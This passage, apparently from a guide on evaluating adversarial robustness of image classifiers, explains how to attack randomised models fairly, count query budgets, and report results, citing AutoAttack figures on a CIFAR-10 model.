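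Results for blank and filled bubbles need to be reported separately. APGD with the logit difference left the SimpleCNN trained on Gray-C with 50% accuracy at 16/255. The attack fooled the model on every blank bubble and on no filled one. A dishonest ballot printer can only alter blank bubbles, so the model's robust accuracy against that attacker was 0%.

### Claiming robustness for a randomised model

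For randomised models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step and accepted a change in Square Attack only if it helped on average over 20 forward passes. They left out FAB for three of the six models they tested because FAB returns images close to the decision boundary, where a small random change can restore the correct label.

APGD-CE then takes 100 × 20 × 2 = 4,000 passes per image, and so does untargeted APGD-DLR. Square Attack with 1,000 iterations takes 20,000. The total of 28,000 is nearly three times what AutoAttack takes on a deterministic model. Cross-entropy matters most here because it was stronger than DLR on every randomised defence in their test.

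Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the randomness to a single value. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, the researcher can gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate falls.

The final score should come from several runs of the classifier on the same altered images. Croce and Hein used five and reported the mean and standard deviation. For the combined result, they kept the altered version of each image that the classifier got wrong most often. Scoring the selected images on fresh runs is safest, because otherwise some of the attacks' apparent success will be luck.

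The report must also specify how many tries the attacker gets. If the classifier mislabels an image 10% of the time and each run is independent, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of at least one error.

### What a report should contain

A report on a deterministic model can fit most of the essential information into two sentences. This is how Croce and Hein's results for the Mądry model could be written:

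On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the model has 87.14% ordinary accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, counting the model as fooled on an image if any of four attacks succeeds. Taken separately, the attacks leave robust accuracies of 44.75% (APGD-CE, 100 iterations, one run), 44.28% (targeted APGD-DLR, 100 iterations, nine targets), 44.75% (targeted FAB, 100 iterations, nine targets) and 53.10% (Square Attack, 5,000 queries, one run).

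The report should also name the software library and version, because Cinà and colleagues found large differences between versions of the same attack. Even careful papers can be unclear about restarts. Croce and Hein mention five restarts for each white-box attack in their introduction, but specify a single run of APGD-CE in the section defining AutoAttack. On images where every run fails, five restarts take five times as much computation as one.

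Releasing the trained model and the code lets other researchers try attacks that the original evaluation left out. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Publishing the altered images as well would let anyone confirm the successful attacks with one forward pass per image.
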